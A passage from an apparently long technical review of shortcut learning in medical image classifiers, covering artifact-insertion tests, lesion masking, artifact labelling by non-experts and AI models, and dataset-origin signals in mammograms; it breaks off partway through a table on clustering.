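The abstract of the 2021 paper reports that inserting black frames changed 22% of predictions from benign to malignant. This figure comes from a test on benign lesions, in which the network classed 31 as malignant before the frames were inserted and 228 afterwards. The increase of 197 is 22% of the 884 images. If the 884 include malignant images, as one sentence in the paper suggests, the share of benign images that switched was higher.

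The 25.6% for DenseNet121 in 2025 includes switches in both directions across all test images, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, frames switched an average of 129 of 7,530 predictions, or about 1.7%. A fairer comparison counts only switches from benign to malignant and divides them by the number of benign images. For the 2025 results, this calculation again assumes about 6,500 benign test images.

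| Study | Network | Frames tested | Switches to malignant, as a share of benign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikołajczyk and colleagues, 2021 | DenseNet121 | One | 22% |
| Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022 | EfficientNet-B2 | Five | 1.6% |
| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, 2025 | EfficientNet-B2 | Five | About 7% |
| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, 2025 | DenseNet121 | Five | About 29% |
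| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, 2025 | ViT | Five | About 77% |

The results for DenseNet121 are now fairly close, but those for EfficientNet-B2 still differ by a factor of more than four. Training may explain part of this difference. The networks went through the training images five times in 2025 and up to 20 times in 2022, when the network's F1 score was also higher (0.92 against 0.87). Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros suggest that better-trained networks are less likely to switch, but the ViT had a good F1 score and by far the most switches.

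The 2021 result also depends heavily on the choice of frame, because the researchers put the same one on every image. In 2022 the number of switches varied widely among the five frames, with a mean of 129 and a median of 77, so the two most disruptive frames must have caused at least 64% of the switches. Thin frames tended to push predictions towards benign and large ones towards malignant, so an average over both kinds doesn't describe either very well.

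Counting switches also misses changes in probability that do not cross the threshold between the classes. In the 2021 test, adding a frame raised the predicted probability of malignancy for benign lesions by an average of 32 percentage points, but the predicted class switched for only 22% of them. A rise from 0.10 to 0.42 does not count as a switch, even though a much smaller rise from 0.49 to 0.51 does. The average change in probability is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of switches.

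### Are pasted artifacts a fair test?

A network may react to a pasted artifact because it looks unnatural. Pewton and colleagues compared small areas at the edge of real and artificial dark corners. The real shadow faded gradually into the skin, while a plain black mask left a hard line that a network could detect. They made a more realistic version by blurring the masked image and then restoring the sharp original in the centre, which left a soft transition around it. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues copied real rulers from other photographs, which also helps, although the lighting and focus may not match the new picture.

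A control artifact can show how much of the reaction comes from the editing. In 2021 Mikołajczyk and colleagues placed red circles on the images as well as frames and rulers. Such circles do not occur naturally in the datasets they considered, so the network could not have learned to link them with a diagnosis. The average change in predicted probability was:

| Added artifact | Benign images | Malignant images |
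|---|---|---|
| Frame | 32.0 points | 30.8 points |
| Ruler | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Red circle | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

The rulers had no more effect on average than a meaningless circle, so this test gives little reason to think the network relied on rulers. The frames had a far larger effect, but a frame changes many more pixels than a small circle does, so the circle is a weak control for it. A better control would be a border of the same size in a colour that never occurs in the data, such as bright green.

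An artifact may also cover part of the lesion. Frames usually don't, but rulers and hair can hide details that the network needs. Researchers can use a mask of the lesion to keep the artifact away from it. They can also paste a skin-coloured strip with the ruler's shape in the same place. If the strip causes as many switches as the ruler, the hidden details are the likely cause.

These controls matter most for determining what the network has learned. A classifier that changes its diagnosis because of a realistic ruler in the image is unreliable for hospital use in either case.

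### The ruler puzzle

In the 2022 and 2025 tests, adding a ruler mostly made a prediction of malignancy less likely. If a network had simply learned the link between rulers and malignant images, adding a ruler should have made that prediction more likely.

The 2022 results for hair offer a clue. Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros also inserted short and dense hair into the test images. Here are the switches beside the shares from their hand labels:

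| Artifact | Found on benign images | Found on malignant images | Malignant predictions switched | Benign predictions switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 21.1% | 28.7% | 7.5% | 0.07% |
| Short hair | 4.5% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 0.16% |
| Dense hair | 11.0% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| Frame | 5.7% | 25.1% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

Rulers were more common on malignant images, dense hair was more common on benign ones, and short hair was about equally common on both. Yet all three pushed predictions towards benign, so the direction of each artifact's correlation with the diagnosis doesn't explain the result. Rulers and hair can both cover part of the lesion. If the network recognises cancer by fine details, covering them would make a malignant lesion look benign, while covering part of a benign lesion would seldom make it look malignant.

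This is probably the simplest explanation, but the published results don't establish it. A few unusual rulers may also have had a large influence. The five rulers in the 2022 test switched 81 predictions on average, with a median of 29, so two of them must have caused more than three quarters of the switches. These two may have covered more of the lesion, or they may have resembled rulers that appeared mainly on benign lesions in the training data.

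It is also possible that the link between rulers and cancer comes from something else in the pictures. Frames are an obvious candidate, because images with frames also have rulers slightly more often. In the 2,000 real images labelled for the 2022 study, the correlations were 0.095 between ruler and malignancy, 0.287 between frame and malignancy, and 0.087 between ruler and frame. The partial correlation between ruler and malignancy, which removes the linear effect of frames, is:

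(0.095 − 0.087 × 0.287) / √((1 − 0.087²)(1 − 0.287²)) ≈ 0.07

The link becomes slightly weaker but stays positive, so frames do not explain the puzzle, though the source dataset might. Most of the malignant images seem to come from ISIC 2019 and all the benign ones from ISIC 2020. A network that can identify the dataset from other features gains little from rulers in general, but it may still associate a certain style of ruler with the newer, mostly benign images. Researchers could check this by pasting rulers from each dataset separately at the edge of the picture.

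Winkler, Kommoss and colleagues, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions and ran a commercial classifier on them. The bars caused harm mostly by increasing false alarms, whereas rulers in the ISIC tests pushed predictions towards benign. The effect of a ruler therefore has to be measured for each classifier, preferably with several kinds of ruler.

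### Photographing the same lesion with and without ink

Photographing a lesion before and after adding a real artifact avoids the problems of digital editing. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with violet surgical pen marks. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. A classifier approved as a medical device in Europe then assessed all three sets of 130 images.

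| Images | Melanomas found (of 23) | Moles wrongly classed as melanoma (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Specificity, the share of harmless lesions that the classifier classifies as harmless, fell from 84% to 46%. The AUC fell much less, so reporting it alone would have made the problem look minor. The AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks the lesions, and ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. The ranking therefore stayed mostly intact, while many moles crossed the fixed threshold for melanoma.

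The small number of melanomas limits what the test can show about missed cancers, since the increase from 22 to 23 is a single lesion. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the full images without ink. Something other than ink outside the lesion may also have misled the classifier, or the classifier may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the image.

The direction of the change fits the researchers' suggestion that ink was more common on melanomas in the training data, but does not prove it. Some melanomas have blue-grey areas, and the classifier may have reacted to the ink's similar colour.

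Two photographs of the same unmarked lesion can differ in angle, focus and lighting. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues studied how such differences affect a certified classifier by testing it on successive photographs of the same lesions. An ink study could include a similar baseline by taking two pictures of each lesion without ink and one with it. If predictions change much more often between the marked and unmarked pictures than between the two unmarked ones, ordinary variation can't explain the difference.

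This method suits ink and rulers, which a doctor can add in seconds. It is less practical for frames, which depend on the camera and zoom, and it can't be used for chest drains, because doctors can't insert one just for an experiment. It also requires new patients, while digital insertion works on thousands of existing images.

### Removing dark corners

Researchers can also erase a real artifact from an image. Pewton and colleagues did this for the 4,124 test images with dark corners, using two standard methods, Navier–Stokes and Telea, that fill an area from the surrounding pixels. They then ran the same network on the original and edited images.

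The effect depended on the size of the corners. When they covered less than a quarter of the picture, removing them barely changed the results. When they covered at least half, the network had classed almost everything as melanoma:

| Images with large dark corners | Melanomas found | Other lesions recognised as harmless | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| Repaired with Navier–Stokes | 81% | 43% | 0.67 |
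| Repaired with Telea | 72% | 50% | 0.68 |

Of the 423 harmless lesions, the network recognised about four before repair with Telea and about 210 after. After repair, it also missed over 100 more of the 423 melanomas, which suggests that it had identified many of them only because of the dark corners. Pewton and colleagues describe similar results from an earlier test of a commercial classifier, in which small and medium corners made little difference but large ones significantly lowered specificity.

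The Manchester result is unusual because the network had never seen a dark corner in training. It therefore cannot have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma, so its mistake is not strictly a shortcut. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the network may have treated the dark area as part of a lesion.

The same thing could explain why some predictions switch to malignant when researchers paste black frames onto images. To find out how much it explains, they could train one network on data in which frames are linked to cancer and another on data in which frames are equally common in both classes. If the same pasted frames switch many more predictions in the first network, that is evidence that it learned the link.

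Coloured patches are a clearer case. As Pewton and colleagues summarise, Nauta and colleagues trained a network on images in which patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they pasted patches onto malignant images, the network missed significantly more cancers. They also erased real patches to measure the effect on predictions, and concluded that the network based its benign predictions partly on the patches. The shift towards benign predictions when patches were added matches the link in the training data, and a bright patch does not look like a benign mole, so the network most likely learned a shortcut.

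### Hiding the lesion

All the tests so far require researchers to know which artifact to look for. Researchers can instead hide the lesion and check whether a network can still predict the diagnosis from the rest of the image. In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on such images, and the networks did better than a benchmark based on the performance of dermatologists who had seen the lesions.

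In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiments with a uniform background. They calculated the average of all the training images and used it to replace everything outside the lesion. Each picture then had the same background, with no rulers, frames or skin of its own. They trained and tested separate networks on each version, ten times each, and report the mean AUC:

| What happens to the lesion | Original background | Uniform background |
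|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Blacked out along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Covered by a black rectangle | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Covered by a black rectangle over at least 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With at least 70% of the image hidden, a network could still reach an AUC of 0.711. Making the background uniform reduced this to 0.598. Much of the information therefore came from the remaining strip around the edge. The strip contains artifacts but also skin, which may hold legitimate clues such as sun damage, so the test can't show which feature the network used.

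The AUC of 0.598 is still above 0.5, although the pictures now differ only in the size and position of the rectangle, which depend on the lesion and on how the doctor framed the photograph. Bissoto and colleagues found that networks trained on images with black rectangles relied much more on the size and position of the lesion. Size can be a real sign of cancer, but the photographs don't share a common scale, so a lesion that looks large may be a small one photographed up close.

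A shortcut that exists only in one dataset should stop working elsewhere, so the researchers also tested the networks trained on ISIC images on the Atlas. With a rectangle hiding 70% or more of each image and the original background left around the edge, the AUC was 0.715, about the same as on the ISIC images. The networks were evidently using something present in both collections, which could be a trace of medical care that is similar in many clinics, a real sign in the surrounding skin, or the size and position of the rectangle.

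These experiments show that the background contains information about the diagnosis, but not that an ordinary network uses it. The researchers trained their networks on images without lesions, so the networks could learn only from the background. A network trained on images that include the lesion may largely ignore the background.

*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training networks on complete images and hiding parts only afterwards. The study used 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection and five diagnoses, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. For every diagnosis, the networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on those showing only the lungs.

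Some of this can be explained without artifacts. The heart lies outside the lung masks, fluid can collect at their edges, and a lung-shaped hole still shows the outline of the lungs. The networks were also not trained on mostly black images, which may have lowered their scores on the images that showed only the lungs. To hide more of the relevant anatomy, the researchers trained other networks on X-rays in which a rectangle covered the lungs and much of the area around them. Even for pneumonia, the hardest diagnosis, these networks reached an AUC of 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60.

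They also asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a small sample of the altered X-rays. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore using information that a trained doctor could not easily see or did not consider relevant.

Unlike the skin networks, the networks trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden did poorly on another collection, ChestX-ray14. Their AUC there was between 0.51 and 0.63, depending on the diagnosis and how much the researchers had hidden. Most of what these networks had learned from the background seems to have been specific to PadChest.

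A network can also pass this kind of test and still rely on a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The main signs are in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so a network should need to see the disc. Networks trained and tested without it were close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44 depending on the shape of the mask. Networks that saw only the disc reached 0.78.

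The researchers then made the visible area around the disc slightly larger, but only in the images with glaucoma. The AUC of the networks trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. These networks were using the size of the visible area, although the size of the disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Hiding the disc could not reveal this, because it removed the misleading feature along with the medical one. A test that hides the lesion would miss hair or ink on top of a mole for the same reason.

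## Who should do the labelling?

People without medical training can label many artifacts well once told what to look for. Choosing which artifacts to label and interpreting the counts require clinical knowledge, such as knowing that a chest drain means treatment has begun. Both also require knowledge of the dataset, including where its images came from and which objects often appear in them.

### Clinical knowledge and knowledge of the dataset

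A layperson can see a tube on an X-ray, but it takes clinical knowledge to realise that the tube could reveal the diagnosis. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which doctors ask an AI coding agent to build a classifier. One doctor wanted a classifier for pneumothorax and warned, without needing any counts, that it might rely on chest drains, since doctors often insert them after making the diagnosis.

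Someone who knew the history of the ISIC Archive was better placed than a dermatologist to suspect that its coloured patches were associated with healthy moles. A dermatologist would recognise a patch but would have no medical reason to make that association, which came from the study of children's moles.

The annotator for *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* had worked on the ISIC collection and its biases for over four years. The study mentions no medical qualification. Such experience helps an annotator recognise a ruler that is mostly out of view or a very faint vignette. Hiding the diagnosis from an experienced annotator is especially important, because they already know which artifacts to expect on malignant images.

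Recording the objects takes less expertise than listing them. Wegley and colleagues split their annotators, who included undergraduates, into four teams. Each team trained for one task, and members moved to other tasks when necessary. Specialists gave clinical guidance, and three project managers did the final validation. Specialists can then spend their time on doubtful cases, such as telling surgical ink from debris, instead of tracing thousands of obvious marks.

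Researchers need clinical knowledge again when they interpret the counts. In the mammograms that Schueppert and colleagues labelled, triangular markers were about six times as common on images with an abnormal result. A researcher who did not know that staff place triangles over lumps might attribute the difference to a particular scanner or clinic and look for the wrong remedy.

### Tubes labelled by people without medical training

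The best test of non-expert labelling is NEATX (Non-Expert Annotations of Tubes in X-rays), which Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) describe in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*. Two of the researchers, with a background in data science but not medicine, first studied a radiology tutorial, a guideline on treating pneumothorax and an illustrated article on tubes in intensive care. They then labelled chest drains in 3,709 NIH images with a pneumothorax label, and four kinds of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection.

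Each annotator worked alone and scored every image 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, from certainly no tube (0) to certainly a tube (1). They could also mark images as unsuitable, such as side views. The final labels cover the images on which both annotators were certain, which left 3,543 of the NIH images (96%) and all 1,011 from PadChest.

A radiologist had labelled drains in 1,592 other NIH images. Cheplygina and colleagues kept these, and any other images of the same patients, out of the set for the non-experts. There is therefore no image-by-image kappa between the non-experts and the radiologist. Instead, the researchers trained a network on the non-expert labels and compared its output with both sets:

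| Labels used for testing | AUC of the drain detector |
|---|---|
| Non-experts | 0.921 |
| Radiologist, first part | 0.926 |
| Radiologist, second part | 0.896 |

The detector agreed with the radiologist about as well as with the annotators whose labels it was trained on. This is good evidence that the radiologist and the annotators were labelling the same thing, but weaker evidence that the annotators labelled individual images correctly. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so a detector can be more accurate than its labels. AUC also depends only on ranking, so a detector could score highly even if its annotators consistently missed the faintest drains.

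It is also unclear how independent the two sets of labels were. The paper describes the first part of the radiologist's labels as training material for the annotators, but says elsewhere that the annotators had no access to the radiologist's work. The second part of the radiologist's labels is therefore safer to compare with the annotators' labels.

For PadChest, the researchers could calculate kappa only against labels taken from written reports. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes (which enter the windpipe through the neck) and 0.72 for chest drains. Agreement was only moderate for feeding tubes that run from the nose to the stomach and for breathing tubes that enter through the mouth. Physicians had labelled the reports for about 10% of these images, and software had labelled the rest. A low kappa could therefore mean that the annotators missed a tube, that the report didn't mention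 it, or that the software misread the report.

Diseases were harder to agree on than tubes. When Cheplygina and colleagues compared several existing sets of labels for the same NIH images, agreement on pneumonia was slight at best. Doctors usually need information beyond the X-ray to diagnose pneumonia, whereas the X-ray alone shows whether a tube is present.

Cheplygina and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to paid crowd workers, who would spend less time learning the task. They also recommend non-expert labels only for training models, because comparing models fairly requires reliable labels and expert involvement.

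### Crowd workers and cost

Crowd workers have labelled skin images for features of the lesion, but not for artifacts. For *ENHANCE*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked students and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate lesions for asymmetry, irregular borders and colour. Three workers rated each lesion after seeing three examples. Workers needed more than 500 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90% to take part.

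The students, the crowd workers and a set of image-processing programs showed low agreement. In a Portuguese collection of 200 lesions, experts' asymmetry ratings separated healthy lesions from abnormal ones, while the crowd's ratings for the two groups partly overlapped. The crowd's border ratings for ISIC images were almost uncorrelated with the diagnosis (−0.02).

These tasks require a judgement on a scale, which is harder than deciding whether a ruler is present. The closest equivalent in artifact labelling is a graded question, such as how dark a corner must be to count as a frame. A clear rule with example pictures probably matters more for such questions than for rulers.

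The workers received $0.05 per task. At that rate, having three people check each of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019 for one artifact would cost about $3,800, before the website's fees. Neither Cheplygina and colleagues nor Wegley and colleagues report how many hours their labelling took. If a yes/no label took 15 seconds, each NEATX annotator would have spent about 20 hours on the 4,720 images, plus time studying. Tracing masks takes far longer than giving yes/no labels.

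### Choosing the next images with a model

Random sampling wastes much of this effort when an artifact is rare. Schueppert and colleagues reduced the waste with active learning, in which a model trained on the first labels helps to select the next images. The procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. People label a random sample.
2. The researchers train a detector on those labels and run it on unlabelled images.
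3. They select images that probably contain each artifact, along with images that the detector could easily mistake for such cases.
4. People label the selected images, and the researchers train the detector again.

Hard negatives are images that look as if they contain the artifact but don't, such as one with a bright calcium deposit that resembles a skin marker. They are useful because they teach the detector to ignore these lookalikes.

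The counts below show the gain. The right-hand column gives the estimated number of each artifact in a random sample of the same size, based on the final detector's results for all 398,458 mammograms.

| Artifact | Among the 22,012 labelled images | Expected in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Round marker | 4,905 | 2,150 |
| Breast implant | 1,815 | 610 |
| Spot compression | 1,250 | 1,880 |
| Triangular marker | 1,186 | 620 |
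| Pacemaker or other device | 286 | 60 |

With active learning, the researchers found nearly five times as many pacemakers and other devices as they would have by random sampling. Spot compression was the only artifact that was less common in the images chosen by active learning than in a random sample.

The selection distorts the artifact ratios among the labelled images and can also miss some artifacts. If the early detector gives low scores to an unusual kind of implant, nobody may ever look at those images. The test images came from the same selected set, so the detector's average AUC of 0.993 may not reflect such misses. A separate random sample, labelled by hand and never used for training, would help with both problems.

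Even so, a detector can be better than the information supplied with a dataset. The spot compression tag supplied with the mammograms missed many cases, and the detector flagged 756 more images than the tag did.

### Do drain detectors work on other patients?

The NIH images have no official drain labels, so several groups have trained detectors on NEATX. The coding agent in Zhao and colleagues' study trained one in 30 minutes on a single graphics card. The agent set a low threshold, counting any score above 0.05 as a drain, to miss as few drains as possible. On held-out NEATX images, the detector found every drain and classified 97.1% of all images correctly. Zhao and colleagues then used it to label the rest of the NIH collection and several others, without checking those labels by hand.

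A drain detector from another group did much worse in a small check. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) trained it on NEATX for *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* and applied it to NIH images without pneumothorax. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) reused its labels in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* and found a drain in three of the five "no drain" images they checked.

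Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if they were a random sample, which Pedersen and colleagues don't claim, the 95% confidence interval would run from 15% to 95%. An error rate of three in five can hardly be typical. In the test set, 12,437 images without pneumothorax were labelled "no drain". If 60% of them had drains, adding them to the 10,494 already labelled "drain" would mean that 78% of all patients without a pneumothorax had a drain.

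The two results don't show that either detector is better, because they come from different kinds of patients. NEATX covers only pneumothorax cases in the NIH data, so the 97.1% applies only to such cases. Neither group reports accuracy on patients without a pneumothorax. The NEATX test may also have been easier than ordinary use if it left out images the annotators were unsure about.

The detector was trained only on pneumothorax cases, which could explain some of its errors, though it explains false alarms better than missed drains. The detector labelled 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as having a drain, which is implausibly high for a treatment that most of these patients would not need. The hand labels show drains in 63% of the test images with a pneumothorax. Drains were common in the training images, and a long tube was likely to be one. In other patients, the detector may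 mistake feeding tubes or lines into veins for drains.

A change in how common drains are would have a similar effect. Kina and Petersen (2026) give a formula in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* for adjusting a predicted probability r when the share of positive cases changes from π to π*:

r* = (π*/π)r / [(π*/π)r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)]

Suppose that 60% of the training images have drains but only 5% of the new images do. A predicted probability of 0.50 should then be lowered to about 0.03. Someone who applied the usual threshold of 0.50 to the uncorrected predictions would record many drains that aren't there.

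The same adjustment would make missed drains more common, so they need another explanation. Pedersen and colleagues describe the three missed drains as small and near a top corner of the image, where a detector could easily miss them. The absence of a pneumothorax is a less likely reason. Many NIH images labelled pneumothorax show a lung that has already re-expanded around a drain, so the training set probably contained similar images.

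To settle the question, someone would need to hand-label a few hundred images without pneumothorax. If 5% of the patients had a drain, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 drains. It would therefore make sense to add extra images with high and middling detector scores, and to correct for the oversampling when calculating the error rates.

Kina and Petersen discarded uncertain labels. Their detector for CheXpert, trained on the students' drain labels from the earlier shortcut study, had an AUC of 0.84 (approximate 95% interval 0.74 to 0.94) on only 60 test images. They kept only images that scored below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of validation-set scores. This should remove many mistakes, but it favours obvious drains and clear images. If doubtful images are more common in one class, a class ratio calculated from the remaining images will be wrong.

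### How label errors change the class ratio

Two figures describe a detector's errors, and they apply equally to a human annotator. Sensitivity is the share of images with the artifact that receive a "yes", and specificity is the share of images without it that receive a "no". If p is the true artifact ratio in a class, the measured one is:

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If frames truly appear in 26% of malignant and 5.2% of benign images in the balanced skin sample, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report them in 27.1% and 9.4%. The ratio between the classes would fall from 5.0 to 2.9, mostly because of false alarms among the benign images.

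The table compares this case with three others. The last two use different error rates for the two classes.

| Errors | True ratios (diseased, healthy) | Measured ratios | True class ratio | Measured class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 26%, 5.2% | 27.1%, 9.4% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Same, but the artifact is ten times rarer | 2.6%, 0.52% | 7.2%, 5.4% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Specificity 98%; sensitivity 95% in diseased images, 60% in healthy ones | 20%, 20% | 20.6%, 13.6% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
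| Sensitivity 90%; specificity 98% in diseased images, 88% in healthy ones | 20%, 10% | 19.6%, 19.8% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If a detector is better than guessing and has equal error rates in both classes, its errors weaken a correlation but don't reverse it. Unequal error rates can create a false correlation or hide a real one. A detector trained only on pneumothorax cases risks having unequal error rates, because its training data included only one of the classes. Pedersen and colleagues combined hand labels for the pneumothorax cases with the detector's labels for the other images. Drains were labelled in 63% of the pneumothorax cases and 46% of the others, a ratio of only 1.4. If drains were actually present in 5% of the patients without pneumothorax, the ratio would be nearly 13.

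Such errors also affect tests of a model. Pedersen and colleagues found an AUC of 0.840 for pneumothorax on images labelled as having drains and 0.812 on those labelled as having none. If many of the detector's labels are wrong, the images without pneumothorax in each group include patients both with and without drains, and the small gap is weak evidence of how much the model relies on drains.

Researchers can correct a measured artifact ratio m if they know the detector's error rates:

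p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the benign frames, this gives (0.094 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 5.2%, as it should. But the correction is unreliable when the artifact is rare. Suppose the researchers estimated the 95% specificity from 200 hand-labelled images without frames. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%, and the corrected class ratio would range from about 13 at 92% to 3.4 at 98%. They would also need to estimate the error rates separately for each class, since they can't assume the rates are equal.

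### Can general AI models label artifacts?

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can look for an artifact from a written description, without hand labels. *Derm1M* (2025) presents DermLIP, a model of this kind for skin images, and uses it to rank dermoscopic images by how well they match words such as "ruler", "hair" or "nail". DermLIP's ten best matches for each word were accurate, while an older model, MONET, had trouble with subtle rulers and did worse on nails.

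Ten good matches don't show how many rulers the model would miss further down the ranking. This kind of search works well for collecting examples for an annotation scheme or choosing which images people label next, but not for calculating artifact ratios.

A model's accuracy also depends heavily on the question. In *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026) tested such models on microscope images of kidney transplants. Agreement with the experts' consensus was almost perfect for detecting blur (kappa 0.989), but average accuracy was only 0.708 for grading the precision and recall of annotations.

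Deciding whether an object reveals a diagnosis seems harder still. Wang and colleagues audited medical exam questions and confirmed very few of the devices suspected of revealing the answer.

Researchers can supply the medical knowledge in the instructions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to score features learned from chest X-rays. For each feature, the model receives a row of X-rays with the relevant areas highlighted and gives a score from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious). The prompt states that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, and lists other possible spurious features such as electrodes, pacemakers, image borders and printed text. As with the NEATX annotators, someone with the right knowledge has already decided what to look for.

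Researchers could test a model more strictly against the existing hand labels by having it label the 4,001 skin images or the radiologist's 1,592 X-rays and reporting its sensitivity and specificity for each artifact. They should report the skin results separately for malignant and benign lesions, because a model that can recognise melanoma may be more likely to report a frame around one, much like an annotator who has seen the diagnosis. Removing the diagnosis from the file name would not prevent this.

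## What does inspection by eye miss, and can algorithms find it?

Hand labelling misses cues too faint to see, artifacts that nobody thought to put on the annotators' list, and artifacts too rare to appear in the sample. Algorithms can find some of these by searching a trained network, or the images themselves, for patterns, but a person still has to work out what the patterns mean.

A network can detect faint cues, such as scanner noise, traces of image compression and slight shifts in colour, because it combines information from every pixel. Suppose the random grain in one scanner's images has a standard deviation of 2.0 grey levels (out of 256), and in another's 2.1. Nobody would see the difference. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so if the grain varies independently from pixel to pixel, a program can estimate its standard deviation with a standard error of about 2/√(2 × 50,176),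 or 0.006. The gap of 0.1 is about 16 times as large. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that networks can even tell a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list depends on its author's knowledge and can go out of date when a new treatment leaves a new kind of trace in the images. Reviewing a network's mistakes without a list, which is how they came across chest drains, avoids these problems. But the reviewer has to notice the pattern, and could overlook a rare group even if the network usually gets it wrong.

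### Mammograms that reveal where they came from

Bissoto and colleagues suspected that skin lesion networks were using features people cannot see. Mammograms provide a clearer example. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compares three collections. One has 5,997 examinations from a breast screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, nearly all normal. The others, CBIS-DDSM and CMMD, contain only abnormal findings confirmed by biopsy as benign or malignant. CBIS-DDSM consists of scanned film, while the other two collections are digital.

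The researchers first removed most of what an artifact annotator would label. A program blacked out everything around the breast, including printed labels and markers, so only marks over the breast itself could have remained. It also flipped images of right breasts to face the same way as left ones and rescaled the brightness of every image to the same range.

They then ran the images through a network that others had trained on mammograms. They left the network unchanged and trained one simple layer on top of it to identify which collection each image came from. This layer was correct for 98.8% to 100% of the images, depending on the collection, with an average AUC of 0.9998. The network's features were much less useful for recognising abnormalities, as the same kind of layer had an AUC of only 0.737 when trained to separate suspicious screening images from normal ones.

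Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest several causes, including film grain, differences between detectors, and the way each manufacturer's software sets the contrast. The women's ages and breast density may also have differed. None of these is an object that an annotator could tick on a list. The researchers did not test these explanations separately or ask radiologists to sort the images, so some of the differences may still be visible. An experienced reader might well recognise scanned film, but the network also separated the two digital collections.

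Origin becomes spuriously correlated with disease when someone pools such collections. The researchers added abnormal images from outside to the screening images used for training, while all the normal images still came from the screening programme. They tested every version on the same screening images:

| Training images | AUC | Suspicious images found |
|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 0.737 | 66% |
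| Screening and CMMD | 0.644 | 55% |
| Screening and CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% |
| All three | 0.620 | 53% |

Adding more examples of disease made the classifier worse. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added images pushed it towards recognising the source instead of the disease, but one of their results doesn't fit that explanation. They also tested the classifiers on mixed sets that included abnormal images from outside sources. A classifier that relied on the source would rank those images above the normal ones almost perfectly. If they made up half of the abnormal images, the AUC for the mixture with CMMD would be about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.644, or 0.82, but the measured AUC was 0.653.

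The experiment therefore shows that the images carry a strong trace of their source, but not that the classifier used it. The outside cases may instead have hurt the classifier because many of them show obvious lesions, from which a network learns little about the subtle ones in screening.

### Clustering a network's internal features

Before a network calculates a diagnosis, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called its internal features. Images that the network processes in a similar way have similar numbers, so a program can sort them into groups, or clusters. In 2019 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether this would reveal the subgroups that a radiologist had already labelled:

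1. Take all the test images of one class, such as pneumothorax, and collect the features from just before the network's output.
2. Divide the images into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each image with the nearest cluster centre. Repeat for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each k, consider only clusters of more than 100 images and select the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the selected pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.
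5. Ask a person to compare the two clusters and look for what distinguishes them.

The researchers checked the result against the radiologist's labels:

| Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains, NIH chest X-rays | 17% | 84% | 80% |
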